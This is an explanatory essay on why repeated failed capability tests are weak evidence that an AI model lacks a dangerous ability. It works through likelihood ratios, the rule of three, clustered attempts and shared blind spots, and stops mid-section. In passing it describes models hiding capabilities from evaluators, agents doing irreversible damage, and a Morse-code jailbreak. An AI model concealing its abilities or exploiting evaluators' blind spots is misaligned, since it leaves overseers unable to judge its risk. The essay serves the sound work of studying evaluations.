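# Why repeated failures to find a dangerous capability in an AI model do not add up to strong evidence of its absence

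## What does one failed capability test show?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do when evaluators try to get its best performance. AI companies run these evaluations on their most advanced models before release, and government institutes and independent testing groups run them too. Many test for dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and many end in a null result, meaning that the model did not show the ability.

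Companies cite null results when they argue that a model is safe to release, sometimes in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system poses an acceptable risk. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers' safety cases up to 2024 relied mainly on inability, the claim that current models lacked the skill to cause a catastrophe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies this type of argument to cyberattacks. The developer picks proxy tasks, which are feasible to run and whose results correlate with ability at the real attack, and sets a score threshold for them. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer concludes that this route to harm is not a concern. The strength of that conclusion depends on how often a model capable of the real attack would fail the same tasks.

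### From a harm to a score

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. Evaluators first choose a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) a model plants in a company's code. They then build a proxy task that resembles the harmful activity or contains easier parts of it. Next, they elicit the model's ability on that task, and finally extrapolate from the score to the harm.

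Elicitation, the third step, covers the prompts, tools, software, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) and effort that evaluators use to draw out a model's ability. The software around a model, usually called a scaffold, may let it run programs, keep notes or try again after an error. These choices matter because a language model has no single fixed level of performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. It adopts a philosophical definition under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Elicitation is the evaluators' attempt to get the model to try. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a published claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one testing configuration.

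A dangerous model can fail a capability test because the proxy task requires something the real attack does not, the prompts are poor, or the scaffold lacks a tool that any competent attacker would have added.

### Why a success settles more than a failure

When evaluators watch a model find and exploit a security flaw, they know it can do so. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat such a success as conclusive and call it a lower bound on what the model can do. The bound applies to the task tested. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but its success rate against real systems could be quite different. Successes can also be spurious, since a model may use a shortcut to reach the right multiple-choice answer, but evaluators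 can check a success by trying to reproduce it.

According to CeSIA's *Limitations*, a section of an AI safety textbook, a model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to draw it out. GPT-4, for example, seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers gave it suitable scaffolding. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) listed among the limits of evaluation that models sometimes have capabilities the research community does not know about. By October 2026, Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* described it as "by now a commonplace" that tests establish only a lower bound on capability.

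Mahran adds another reason, unrelated to careless prompting. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator can, and more, can answer as though it drew no finer ones, and its answers will not reveal this. But a model cannot fake a distinction it is unable to draw, because it cannot respond to a difference it cannot detect. On this argument, behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but they can show that it lacks one only if the model cooperates. The theorem matters most for models that hide what they can do, since an ordinary weak test can miss a capability even when the model hides nothing.

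The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current evaluation methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment. It adds that finding no risks through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, does not imply that risks are low, because testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws. It also reports that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

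The other review, the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), lists research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed in April 2025. It concludes that today's tests are "not yet sufficient" for excluding any particular dangerous ability or behaviour. Its example is a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after its release. Song and colleagues call for better elicitation and for efficient ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart disagree that such improvements would be enough, because they hold that no amount of thoroughness within the present approach will yield an upper bound.

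A test that gives only a lower bound on a capability cannot prove its absence, but a null result can still be some evidence of absence. Barnett and Thiergart write only that a failure to elicit a capability does not, on its own, provide strong evidence of its absence. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluation results are inferences about capability and never direct measurements, so anyone who uses a score needs an explicit theory connecting it to capability. For null results, a simple theory with two hypotheses and one probability is enough to begin with.

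### Present or absent, and for whom

A capability is "present" if some elicitation within reach of a specified actor would produce it, and "absent" if none would. The actor might be a lone criminal with a chatbot subscription, or a state agency with stolen model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). For some risks the actor is the model itself, which Barnett and Thiergart warn might use abilities that human evaluators failed to find.

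The hypotheses are useful only if they specify an actor. Otherwise, "absent" would mean that no prompt, tool or training run anyone could ever devise would elicit the capability, and a finite test provides little evidence for that. Kaur (2026) makes the point formally in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*: if the question is whether a model could produce a rare output under any possible elicitation, a null result is almost as probable when it could as when it could not.

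Specifying the actor also partly settles the dispute about upper bounds. Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that sets an upper bound on a model's performance. This appears to contradict Barnett and Thiergart, but the bound is relative to a particular adversary. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than all the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, so if the team cannot elicit a capability, the terrorists probably cannot either. No red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which is roughly what a developer faces after publishing a model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing can set such a bound for human misuse if evaluators outdo the attackers, but they doubt that current evaluators do. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether evaluators are better than the attackers they imitate.

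As scaffolds and fine-tuning methods improve, people can gain access to a capability that they could not get from the same model before. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes how a third party with a better scaffold or more computing power can get more out of a model than the developer's own test did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for handling severe risks, aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities", but AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the same policy as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

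Successful tests can also be hard to interpret, because evaluators sometimes have access that the actor lacks, such as to a version of the model without safety training. If they succeed only with that access, they have shown that the model has the ability, but someone who can only type into a chat window may still be unable to get the model to use it.

### The weight of one null result

The miss probability of a test is the chance that it returns a null result although the capability is present. A test that would overlook half of all capable models has a miss probability of 0.5. The likelihood ratio compares the two hypotheses:

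likelihood ratio = P(null result if absent) ÷ P(null result if present)

A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the likelihood ratio is larger. This ratio is the probability that the test finds nothing if the model lacks the capability, divided by the probability that it finds nothing if the model has it, which is the miss probability. If the test never credits a model with a capability it lacks, the numerator is 1 and the ratio is 1 divided by the miss probability.

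If a test has a miss probability of 0.5, and evaluators put the chance that a model has the capability at 30% before testing, one null result lowers that chance to about 18%. Among 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability and 700 would not. The test would return a null result for all 700 and for 150 of the 300. Capable models would therefore account for 150 of the 850 null results, or 17.6%. Each null result has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of absence.

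The same calculation is quicker to repeat using odds. A 30% chance that the capability is present is odds of 3 to 7. A null result divides those odds by the likelihood ratio of 2, giving 3 to 14, or 3 in 17, which is again 17.6%.

The null result in this example is therefore only weak evidence that the capability is absent. Its strength depends almost entirely on the miss probability, and the 0.5 used here is invented. To measure that probability, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the capability, on which they can count how often the test misses. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none publish the resulting miss rate. Without some estimate of that rate, a reader cannot tell how much weight to give the null result.

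The numerator, which is the chance that a test fails when the capability is absent, also matters. Some procedures produce successes against models that lack the capability, perhaps because the scoring accepts fluent but useless instructions. Kaur compares two invented red-teaming campaigns, using elevated and acceptable risk as the hypotheses and the inverse of the ratio used here. Both campaigns succeed against 90% of the risky models. The first also succeeds against 10% of the acceptable ones, so the ratio for a failure is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. The second succeeds against 85% of them, so the ratio is only 0.15 to 0.1, or 1.5. If the chance of elevated risk starts at 30%, a failure would lower it to 4.5% in the first campaign and 22% in the second. A high success rate against risky models is therefore not enough to make a failure informative.

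### Ten null results, multiplied

If each further test had a 0.5 chance of missing the capability, regardless of the earlier results, every null result would halve the odds again. A second would bring them to 3 to 28, lowering the chance that the capability is present from 18% to just under 10%. A third would lower it to about 5%. After ten, the likelihood ratios would multiply to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the odds would be 3 to 7,168, and the chance would be about 0.04%, or one in 2,400. The table gives the same calculation for better and worse tests, always from a starting chance of 30%.

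| Miss probability | Likelihood ratio of one null result | Chance present after one | Chance present after ten, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.1% | about 4 in 100 billion |
| 0.5 | 2 | 17.6% | 0.04% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 27.8% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 29.8% | 28% |

The top right-hand figure is suspect, because ten tests cannot justify that much confidence in any claim about a language model.

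The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on an assumption. The probability that ten tests all miss a capable model is the chance that the first misses it, times the chance that the second misses it given that the first did, and so on through the tenth. Using 0.5 for each of these chances assumes conditional independence, which means that when the capability is present, one test's miss doesn't make any other test's miss more likely.

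The condition "given that the capability is present" is easy to overlook, but the assumption would be false without it. Tests of the same model tend to agree because their results all depend on whether that model has the capability. In the example, a test returns a null result for 850 of the 1,000 models, or 85%. Among those 850, a second, conditionally independent test returns a null result for about 91%, because a larger share of them lack the capability. This agreement is harmless because the calculation already allows for it.

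The first test misses 150 of the 300 capable models. If the second misses 75 of those, the misses are independent and the likelihood ratios multiply. If the tests share a blind spot, meaning a condition under which they all miss a capability that is present, the second may miss the same 150. The probability that the model has the capability would then stay at 18%.

Whether multiplication might be appropriate depends on what the evaluators repeated. They can make more attempts within one test by giving the model the same tasks again with the same prompts and tools, or they can run more tests, changing the elicitation, the task design or the team. It may be unclear which of these a published count records. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and that counting a hundred trials is the most likely way to misuse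 the formula in the evaluator's favour.

Kaur defines independent replication as restarting the procedure from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed (the number that determines the random choices in a model's answers) and nothing carried over. A new seed deals with bad luck in a single run, but not with a missing tool, which will be missing on every run.

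## What does repeating the same test add?

Repeating a test makes evaluators less likely to miss a behavior by chance. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of AI agents that do irreversible damage while working on a task, reports 32 runs of a highly capable model on one task. The model did damage in 5 runs and completed the task properly in the other 27, so an auditor who watched one run would miss the problem 84% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no damage is still 18% after ten runs, and it takes 18 runs to bring it below 5%. The same arithmetic applies to a capability that a model shows only on some attempts.

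With many attempts, evaluators can also estimate how often the model succeeds, rather than only whether it has the capability. If the capability is wholly absent, the success rate is zero. Attempts that all fail can make a high rate implausible, but they cannot establish that the rate is exactly zero.

### Three divided by n

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest success rate still reasonably compatible with the result, which is close to 3/n when n is large. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper. Zero successes in 100 attempts puts the success rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were above 3%, 100 attempts would produce at least one success more than 95%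 of the time.

The rule of three is rough for small n. After ten failures, it puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths or complications for keyhole operations. The paper applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. Drug-safety specialists also use the rule, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes, to set an upper limit on the rate of side effects that never appeared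 in a trial.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns the same reasoning into a formal test for AI. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate, p₀, above which the capability would matter for policy, and runs independent trials. A one-sided test then determines whether the successes are few enough to conclude that the true rate is below p₀. If the model never succeeds and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of wrongly reaching that conclusion, a threshold of 1% requires 299 trials and a threshold of 0.1% requires 2,995.

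Evaluators can reduce the number of attempts by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once it is strong enough in either direction. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that this would save up to 40% of attempts on average when the capability is absent. Evaluators who test for several capabilities need more attempts, because each extra test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities, so testing for ten raises the requirement from 299 attempts to 528 per capability.

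Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, meaning the evaluators had run too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims implied. The problem is common in other kinds of AI evaluation. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that when people compare two models and no clear winner emerges, the reason is often that there were too few judgments, not that the models are equally good.

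Testing for success rates as low as 1% can be worthwhile, because attackers can also try repeatedly. Someone who makes 300 attempts at a 1% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) studies the general problem of behaviours that are too rare to appear in an evaluation but become likely once people use the model at scale.

How much an attacker gains from repetition depends on whether they can recognise a success. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed records of a small model that had answered 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 answers was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. The 88% figure is the better comparison for an attacker who can run an exploit and see whether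 it works, while the 45% figure may be closer for a novice with 256 different sets of laboratory instructions.

### When attempts come in clusters

The rule of three assumes independent attempts, but the attempts in most evaluations are not independent. Typically, a model gets several tries at each of a set of tasks. It will mostly succeed at an easy task and mostly fail at a very hard one, so tries at the same task tend to have similar results. Another try at the same task therefore adds less information than a try at a new one.

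Survey researchers met this problem when they interviewed several people from the same household. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike results within one group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups:

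ρ = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance within groups)

In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish used ρ to calculate how much precision a clustered survey loses. With m results in each group, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective number of results, n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ), is the number of results divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent results that would estimate the average equally well. When ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and every result counts in full. The design effect rises to m when ρ is 1, so each group counts as only one result. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that, in medical surveys, there would be no point in measuring a second patient at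 a clinic if all its patients were identical.

Suppose that evaluators give a model 10 tasks with 10 attempts at each, and that ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 100 attempts give as much information as 100 ÷ 5.5, or about 18, independent attempts. Making 1,000 attempts at each task would raise this only to just under 20, because a single task can never give more information than 1/ρ independent attempts, which is 2 here. One hundred different tasks with one attempt each would give as much information as 100 independent attempts, provided that the tasks are unrelated.

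A ρ of 0.5 is realistic. Bay and Yearick used released records of two models attempting each of a set of mathematics problems 10,000 times, and estimated ρ at between 0.41 and 0.61. For estimating a model's average score, 10,000 attempts at one problem were worth about two independent attempts. The correlation can be higher when a model repeats a judgement. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found ρ between 0.50 and 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt, so the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

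Published reports often leave out the information needed for this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the harm rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the evaluators sampled five for each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card does not report how many of these were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. It does note that about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt were disrupted, so responses to the same prompt did vary. If ρ were 0.5, the 1,640 responses would be equivalent to about 547 independent ones.

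The effective number applies to a model's average over tasks. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do one particular task should still repeat it. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions on the same problems and found that a model's success rate on a given problem barely changed between them. Attempts at one problem behaved like independent trials with a fixed chance of success, and the correlation came from differences between problems. Each new attempt at a problem therefore had the same chance of producing a first success. On one set of competition problems, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on 27% of attempts but solved 98% of the problems at least once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who allowed one attempt per problem would have recorded a failure on about 73% of them, even though the model could solve nearly all of those.

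### Why eighteen is only an approximation

Putting the 18 effective attempts into the rule of three gives only an approximate bound. If all 100 attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate becomes 3/18, or 17%, instead of 3%. This change is in the right direction, but the design effect describes how much the average would vary, while the rule of three depends on the probability of getting no successes at all. Two sets of results can have the same variance and different chances of being all zeros, so Kaur calls the substitution a first-order heuristic. The exact version of the bound is also defined only for a whole number of independent trials, and the effective number is rarely whole.

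The beta-binomial model calculates the probability of all zeros directly. It assumes that every task has its own hidden success rate, which comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average success rate is α/(α + β), and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). The chance that all m attempts at one task fail is

β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+m−1)/(α+β+m−1)

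Each fraction is larger than the one before because each failure makes it more likely that the task is a hard one, so the next failure is less surprising. For several unrelated tasks, the evaluator multiplies their probabilities.

In the example, ρ = 0.5 means that α + β = 1. With an average success rate of about 10%, ten tasks with ten attempts each would then produce no successes 5% of the time. The upper bound is therefore about 10%, compared with 3% from treating the 100 attempts as independent and 17% from counting them as 18. Under this model, the 100 failures are worth about 29 independent ones for a null result. The 10% also depends on the assumed curve, since a different curve with the same average and the same ρ would give a somewhat different bound.

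The evaluators also need a value for ρ, which they cannot estimate from their own results when every attempt has failed. Those results do not vary within or between tasks, so the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. They have to use a value from a model that sometimes succeeds on the same tasks, or show how the bound changes over a range of plausible values.

### Ten failures and an unknown success rate

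Uncertainty about the success rate also weakens the likelihood ratio. The figure of 1,024 for ten independent failures depends on knowing that a capable model would fail each attempt half the time, but evaluators who have seen only failures do not know this.

Suppose instead that, if the capability is present, its success rate p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of n failures is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). Ten failures then have a probability of 1/11 if the capability is present and 1 if it is absent, so the likelihood ratio is 11. They lower a 30% chance that the capability is present to 3.8%, compared with 0.04% when the miss probability was known to be 0.5.

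Both calculations give a ratio of 2 after the first failure, because the average miss probability is 0.5 in each. They differ after that, as the second failure multiplies the ratio by 3/2, the third by 4/3 and the tenth by only 11/10. Early failures make high success rates unlikely, and more failures are expected at low rates, so each new one is less informative. This is again a beta-binomial model, with α and β both equal to 1, so ρ = 1/3.

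Even a likelihood ratio of 11 may overstate the evidence from ten failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that treating all rates as equally likely puts half the weight on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about most rare events. If a capable model's success rate were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10%, ten failures would have a probability of 62%, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.6. The 30% chance that the model has the capability would fall only to 21%.

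Prior knowledge can also make a record with no events more reassuring. Winkler and colleagues reconsider an example from the 1983 paper, in which none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new X-ray contrast agent. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. The old agent was known to cause reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the bound falls to 0.11% if we start by assuming that the new one is probably similar. They conclude that analysts should state what they know and report the whole range of uncertainty, because any starting assumption has a large effect when there are no events. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities seldom have a comparable record, and one who assumes that capable models rarely succeed will draw a very different conclusion from the same ten failures than one who assumes they often do.

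### When a clean result is strong evidence

Clean results still have some value. Kaur tabulates the probability of "false certification", in which a model with a given true rate of harmful outputs produces none in a test of a given size. Eight widely used test suites that Kaur audited contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. The last column below is for a hypothetical test far larger than any of them.

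| True rate of harmful outputs | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

A run of 520 clean results is strong evidence against a behaviour that would occur once in 100 prompts. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1% with an acceptable rate of 0.5%. A clean run of 520 favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which would reduce a 30% chance of the higher rate to 3%. Kaur therefore argues that critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether have overcorrected. One harmful output in 520 would also favour the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean run, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five.

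When the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run favours the lower one by a factor of only 1.3, and the 30% chance falls to 25%. For harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would shift the odds between a given rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. Kaur concludes that arguments about such rare harms must rely on other kinds of evidence.

The table assumes independent prompts, but real benchmarks often contain many rewordings of the same template. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.1, the chance of falsely certifying a model with a 1% rate would rise from 0.5% to about 8% under the beta-binomial model.

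The extreme case of clustering is an expert's hundred-message campaign, which Kaur counts as a single trial. After one failed campaign, the exact upper bound on its success rate is 95%, and after five fresh campaigns that all fail, it is still 45%. A single campaign can still provide strong evidence if evaluators know how often it works. Kaur's hypothetical campaign with a likelihood ratio of 9 gives as much evidence when it fails as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark on which a risky model reveals the capability once in 1,000 prompts.

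In capability evaluations, a modest number of attempts can therefore be enough when the elicitation works well. If a capable model would succeed on one attempt in ten, 29 independent failures bring the chance of missing it below 5%. That one-in-ten rate is for the prompts, tools and scaffold that the evaluators used.

### The bound belongs to the procedure

A model's success rate depends on how evaluators try to elicit the capability, so repeating a test cannot make up for an omission shared by every run. For example, a model might be able to break into a test network if it had a port scanner, but its evaluators don't provide one. If it fails 10,000 times, the rule of three correctly puts its success rate without a scanner below 0.03%. The upper bound on its success rate with a scanner is still 100%, however many times the evaluators repeat the test without one.

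Kaur distinguishes the distribution of inputs in a test from the distribution of inputs in actual use. Harmful behaviour could be concentrated on inputs that users send all the time but the test almost never includes. Without an assumption that links the two distributions, finding no harmful outputs in the test places no upper limit on their rate in use. To see how much the distributions differ in practice, Kaur measured the similarity between prompts from two adversarial benchmarks and 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble a determined attacker's messages.

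Searching harder does not remove the problem either. Evaluators can run an optimiser, a program that adjusts its prompts step by step to provoke a target behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* points out that optimisers miss behaviours when they search the wrong attack surface or get stuck before reaching the best attack. For example, an optimiser that searches only over the wording of a single message will never find an attack that needs a long conversation, however many times evaluators restart it.

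## What do further tests add if they may share a blind spot?

If a test misses a capability because it doesn't give the model a port scanner, evaluators can write new tasks, change the prompts or ask another team to try. But if nobody supplies a scanner, the new tests will miss the capability too. Evaluators rarely know whether such a gap exists, so when they interpret a run of null results, they have to allow some chance that every test had the same gap.

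Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures coincide perfectly. Real sets of tests usually fall somewhere in between, and a model with two probabilities can describe these intermediate cases.

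### A floor that more tests cannot lower

Suppose that a model has the capability. Let c be the probability that the tests share a blind spot, in which case all of them return null results, however many there are. Otherwise, with probability 1 − c, each test misses the capability independently with probability b. The probability that n tests all return null results is then

P(all n null | present) = c + (1 − c)bⁿ

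The first term is the case in which the tests are blind. The second is the case in which they could have found the capability but each happened to miss it. More tests shrink only the second term, so the sum approaches c and never falls below it. If the tests never credit a model with a capability it lacks, the likelihood ratio is

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (c + (1 − c)bⁿ)

This ratio never exceeds 1/c. If there is a one-in-five chance that none of the tests can detect the capability, null results can favour absence by at most a factor of five, however many there are.

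If c = 0.2 and b = 0.375, a single test misses a capable model with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, as in the earlier example of ten multiplied null results, so the first null result has a likelihood ratio of 2. Two null results have a combined ratio of 3.2, compared with 4 if the tests were independent. Ten have a combined ratio of just under 5, compared with 1,024 for independent tests.

| Null results | Likelihood ratio | Chance present, starting from 30% | Equivalent independent tests | Chance the tests are blind, if the capability is present |
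|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 17.6% | 1.0 | 40% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 11.8% | 1.7 | 64% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 9.4% | 2.0 | 83% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 8.1% | 2.3 | 97% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.9% | 2.3 | 99.98% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.9% | 2.3 | over 99.99% |

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have the capability, and the tests cannot detect it in 60 of those. Ten tests will almost certainly expose the other 240. That leaves 760 models that never succeeded, and 60 of them, or 7.9%, have the capability. An eleventh test of the same kind would leave the same 760.

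The fourth column gives the effective number of tests, which is how many independent tests, each with the same miss probability as a single real one, would produce the same likelihood ratio. It equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio divided by the logarithm of 1 over the miss probability. Here the miss probability is 0.5 and the likelihood ratio for ten null results is about 5, or 2 to the power 2.3, so the ten are equivalent to about 2.3 independent null results. The effective number in the previous section measured how precisely a set of results estimates an average, so the two can differ for the same tests.

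The same formula applies to a problem in cryptography. Encryption software often has to check that a very large number is prime. Each round of a standard check, the Rabin–Miller test, catches a number that is not prime at least three times in four, so k rounds should accept one with a probability of at most 4⁻ᵏ. After 64 rounds that is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) point out that a memory error could change one bit of the program and make it accept every number in every round. They estimate the chance of such an error over a month at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, and this is c in the formula. The risk of accepting a number that is not prime is then more than 2⁸⁰ times the 2⁻¹²⁸ calculated from the test alone. Extra rounds do not reduce this risk, but error-correcting memory does, because it lowers c.

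### What a long run says about the tests

The last column of the table follows from the same two terms. If the capability is present and n tests have missed it, the probability that they share a blind spot is

P(blind | present, all n null) = c ÷ (c + (1 − c)bⁿ)

If the capability is present, the probability that the tests cannot find it is 20% before testing. It rises to 40% after one null result, since the overall chance of that result was 50% and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. After ten null results it is over 99.9%, because working tests could miss the capability once by chance but would be very unlikely to miss it ten times.

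This holds only if the capability is present, which the evaluators do not know. Suppose the tests have a 20% chance of being blind, whether or not the model has the capability. After ten null results, that chance rises only to about 26%, because most models that produce such a run lack the capability. A run of null results therefore gives little warning that the tests don't work.

In other settings, additional unanimous results can weaken a conclusion. Gunn and colleagues model a police line-up in which an unbiased witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assume that one line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that witnesses then pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt peaks below 95% after three unanimous identifications,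 then falls. Unbiased witnesses often fail to recognise a guilty person, so a long unanimous run is more likely to come from a biased line-up.

In the model of capability tests above, confidence in absence levels off instead of falling. An AI model that lacks the capability returns null results every time, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio stays at 1. Confidence can fall if the tests sometimes credit a model with a capability it lacks. Suppose each working test does so 5% of the time, and the shared fault is a broken scoring program that records every attempt as a failure. With the other numbers unchanged, the likelihood ratio peaks at about 4.0 after five null results, falls to 3.4 after ten and is almost exactly 1 after 100. By then a clean record is mainly evidence of a broken scorer, which would produce it for any model.

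### Why a correlation coefficient is not enough

The correlation between tests does not determine how much evidence a long run of null results provides. Two sets of tests can have the same miss probability and the same correlation, yet null results from one set can be much stronger evidence that the capability is absent.

Suppose each test misses a capable model half the time, and the intraclass correlation ρ between any two tests of the same model is 0.25. The example with c = 0.2 has these values. So does a beta-binomial model, the kind used earlier for clustered attempts, with α = β = 1.5. In the beta-binomial model, some capable models are harder to expose than others, but no group of them is impossible to expose.

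| Null results | Likelihood ratio, independent tests | Likelihood ratio, beta-binomial | Likelihood ratio, shared blind spot (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17.8 | 5.0 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 455 | 5.0 |

The last two columns agree for one and two null results but differ from the third null result onward. In the beta-binomial model, evidence grows slowly but without limit, and 100 null results would lower a 30% chance that the capability is present to about 0.1%. With a shared blind spot, the chance would still be 7.9%. The usual design-effect formula, which uses only ρ, gives 3.1 effective tests out of ten in both models. Measured by likelihood, however, ten null results are equivalent to 4.2 independent tests in the beta-binomial model and 2.3 in the blind-spot model.

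*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the blind-spot formula to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Its first calculation used a miss probability of 10% and a correlation of about 0.44, and found that no number of similar auditors could bring the chance of missing a fault below 4.6%. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that these two inputs do not establish any such floor. A beta-binomial model with the same inputs gives the same results for one and two auditors, but the chance that all auditors miss the fault is 3.2% for three auditors and 0.94% for nine, compared with 4.65% and 4.64% under the paper's model.

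Ghanem and Al-Bander now treat their floor as an upper limit, because among models that treat the tests as interchangeable, theirs puts the most weight on complete blindness for a given miss probability m and correlation ρ. That weight, c, is ρm ÷ (ρm + 1 − m), which is 0.2 when m is 0.5 and ρ is 0.25. Measuring the correlation between pairs of tests therefore gives the worst case. Learning how far the true value is from it would require data on how often three or more tests miss the same capability.

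The chance that the tests are completely or almost completely blind therefore limits how much evidence a long run of null results can provide. Suppose that in the 20% case each test misses the capability with probability 0.99 instead of 1. The likelihood ratio then has no ceiling, but it is still only 5.5 after ten null results and about 14 after 100.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have worked for decades on this problem, which they call common-cause failure. A plant may have two emergency pumps in case one breaks down, but a flood can disable both. In 1975 Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to account for such failures using the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its backups. Ghanem and Al-Bander adapted their formula from this method.

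For capability tests, the counterpart of the beta factor is the share of one test's misses that come from the shared blind spot:

β = c ÷ (c + (1 − c)b)

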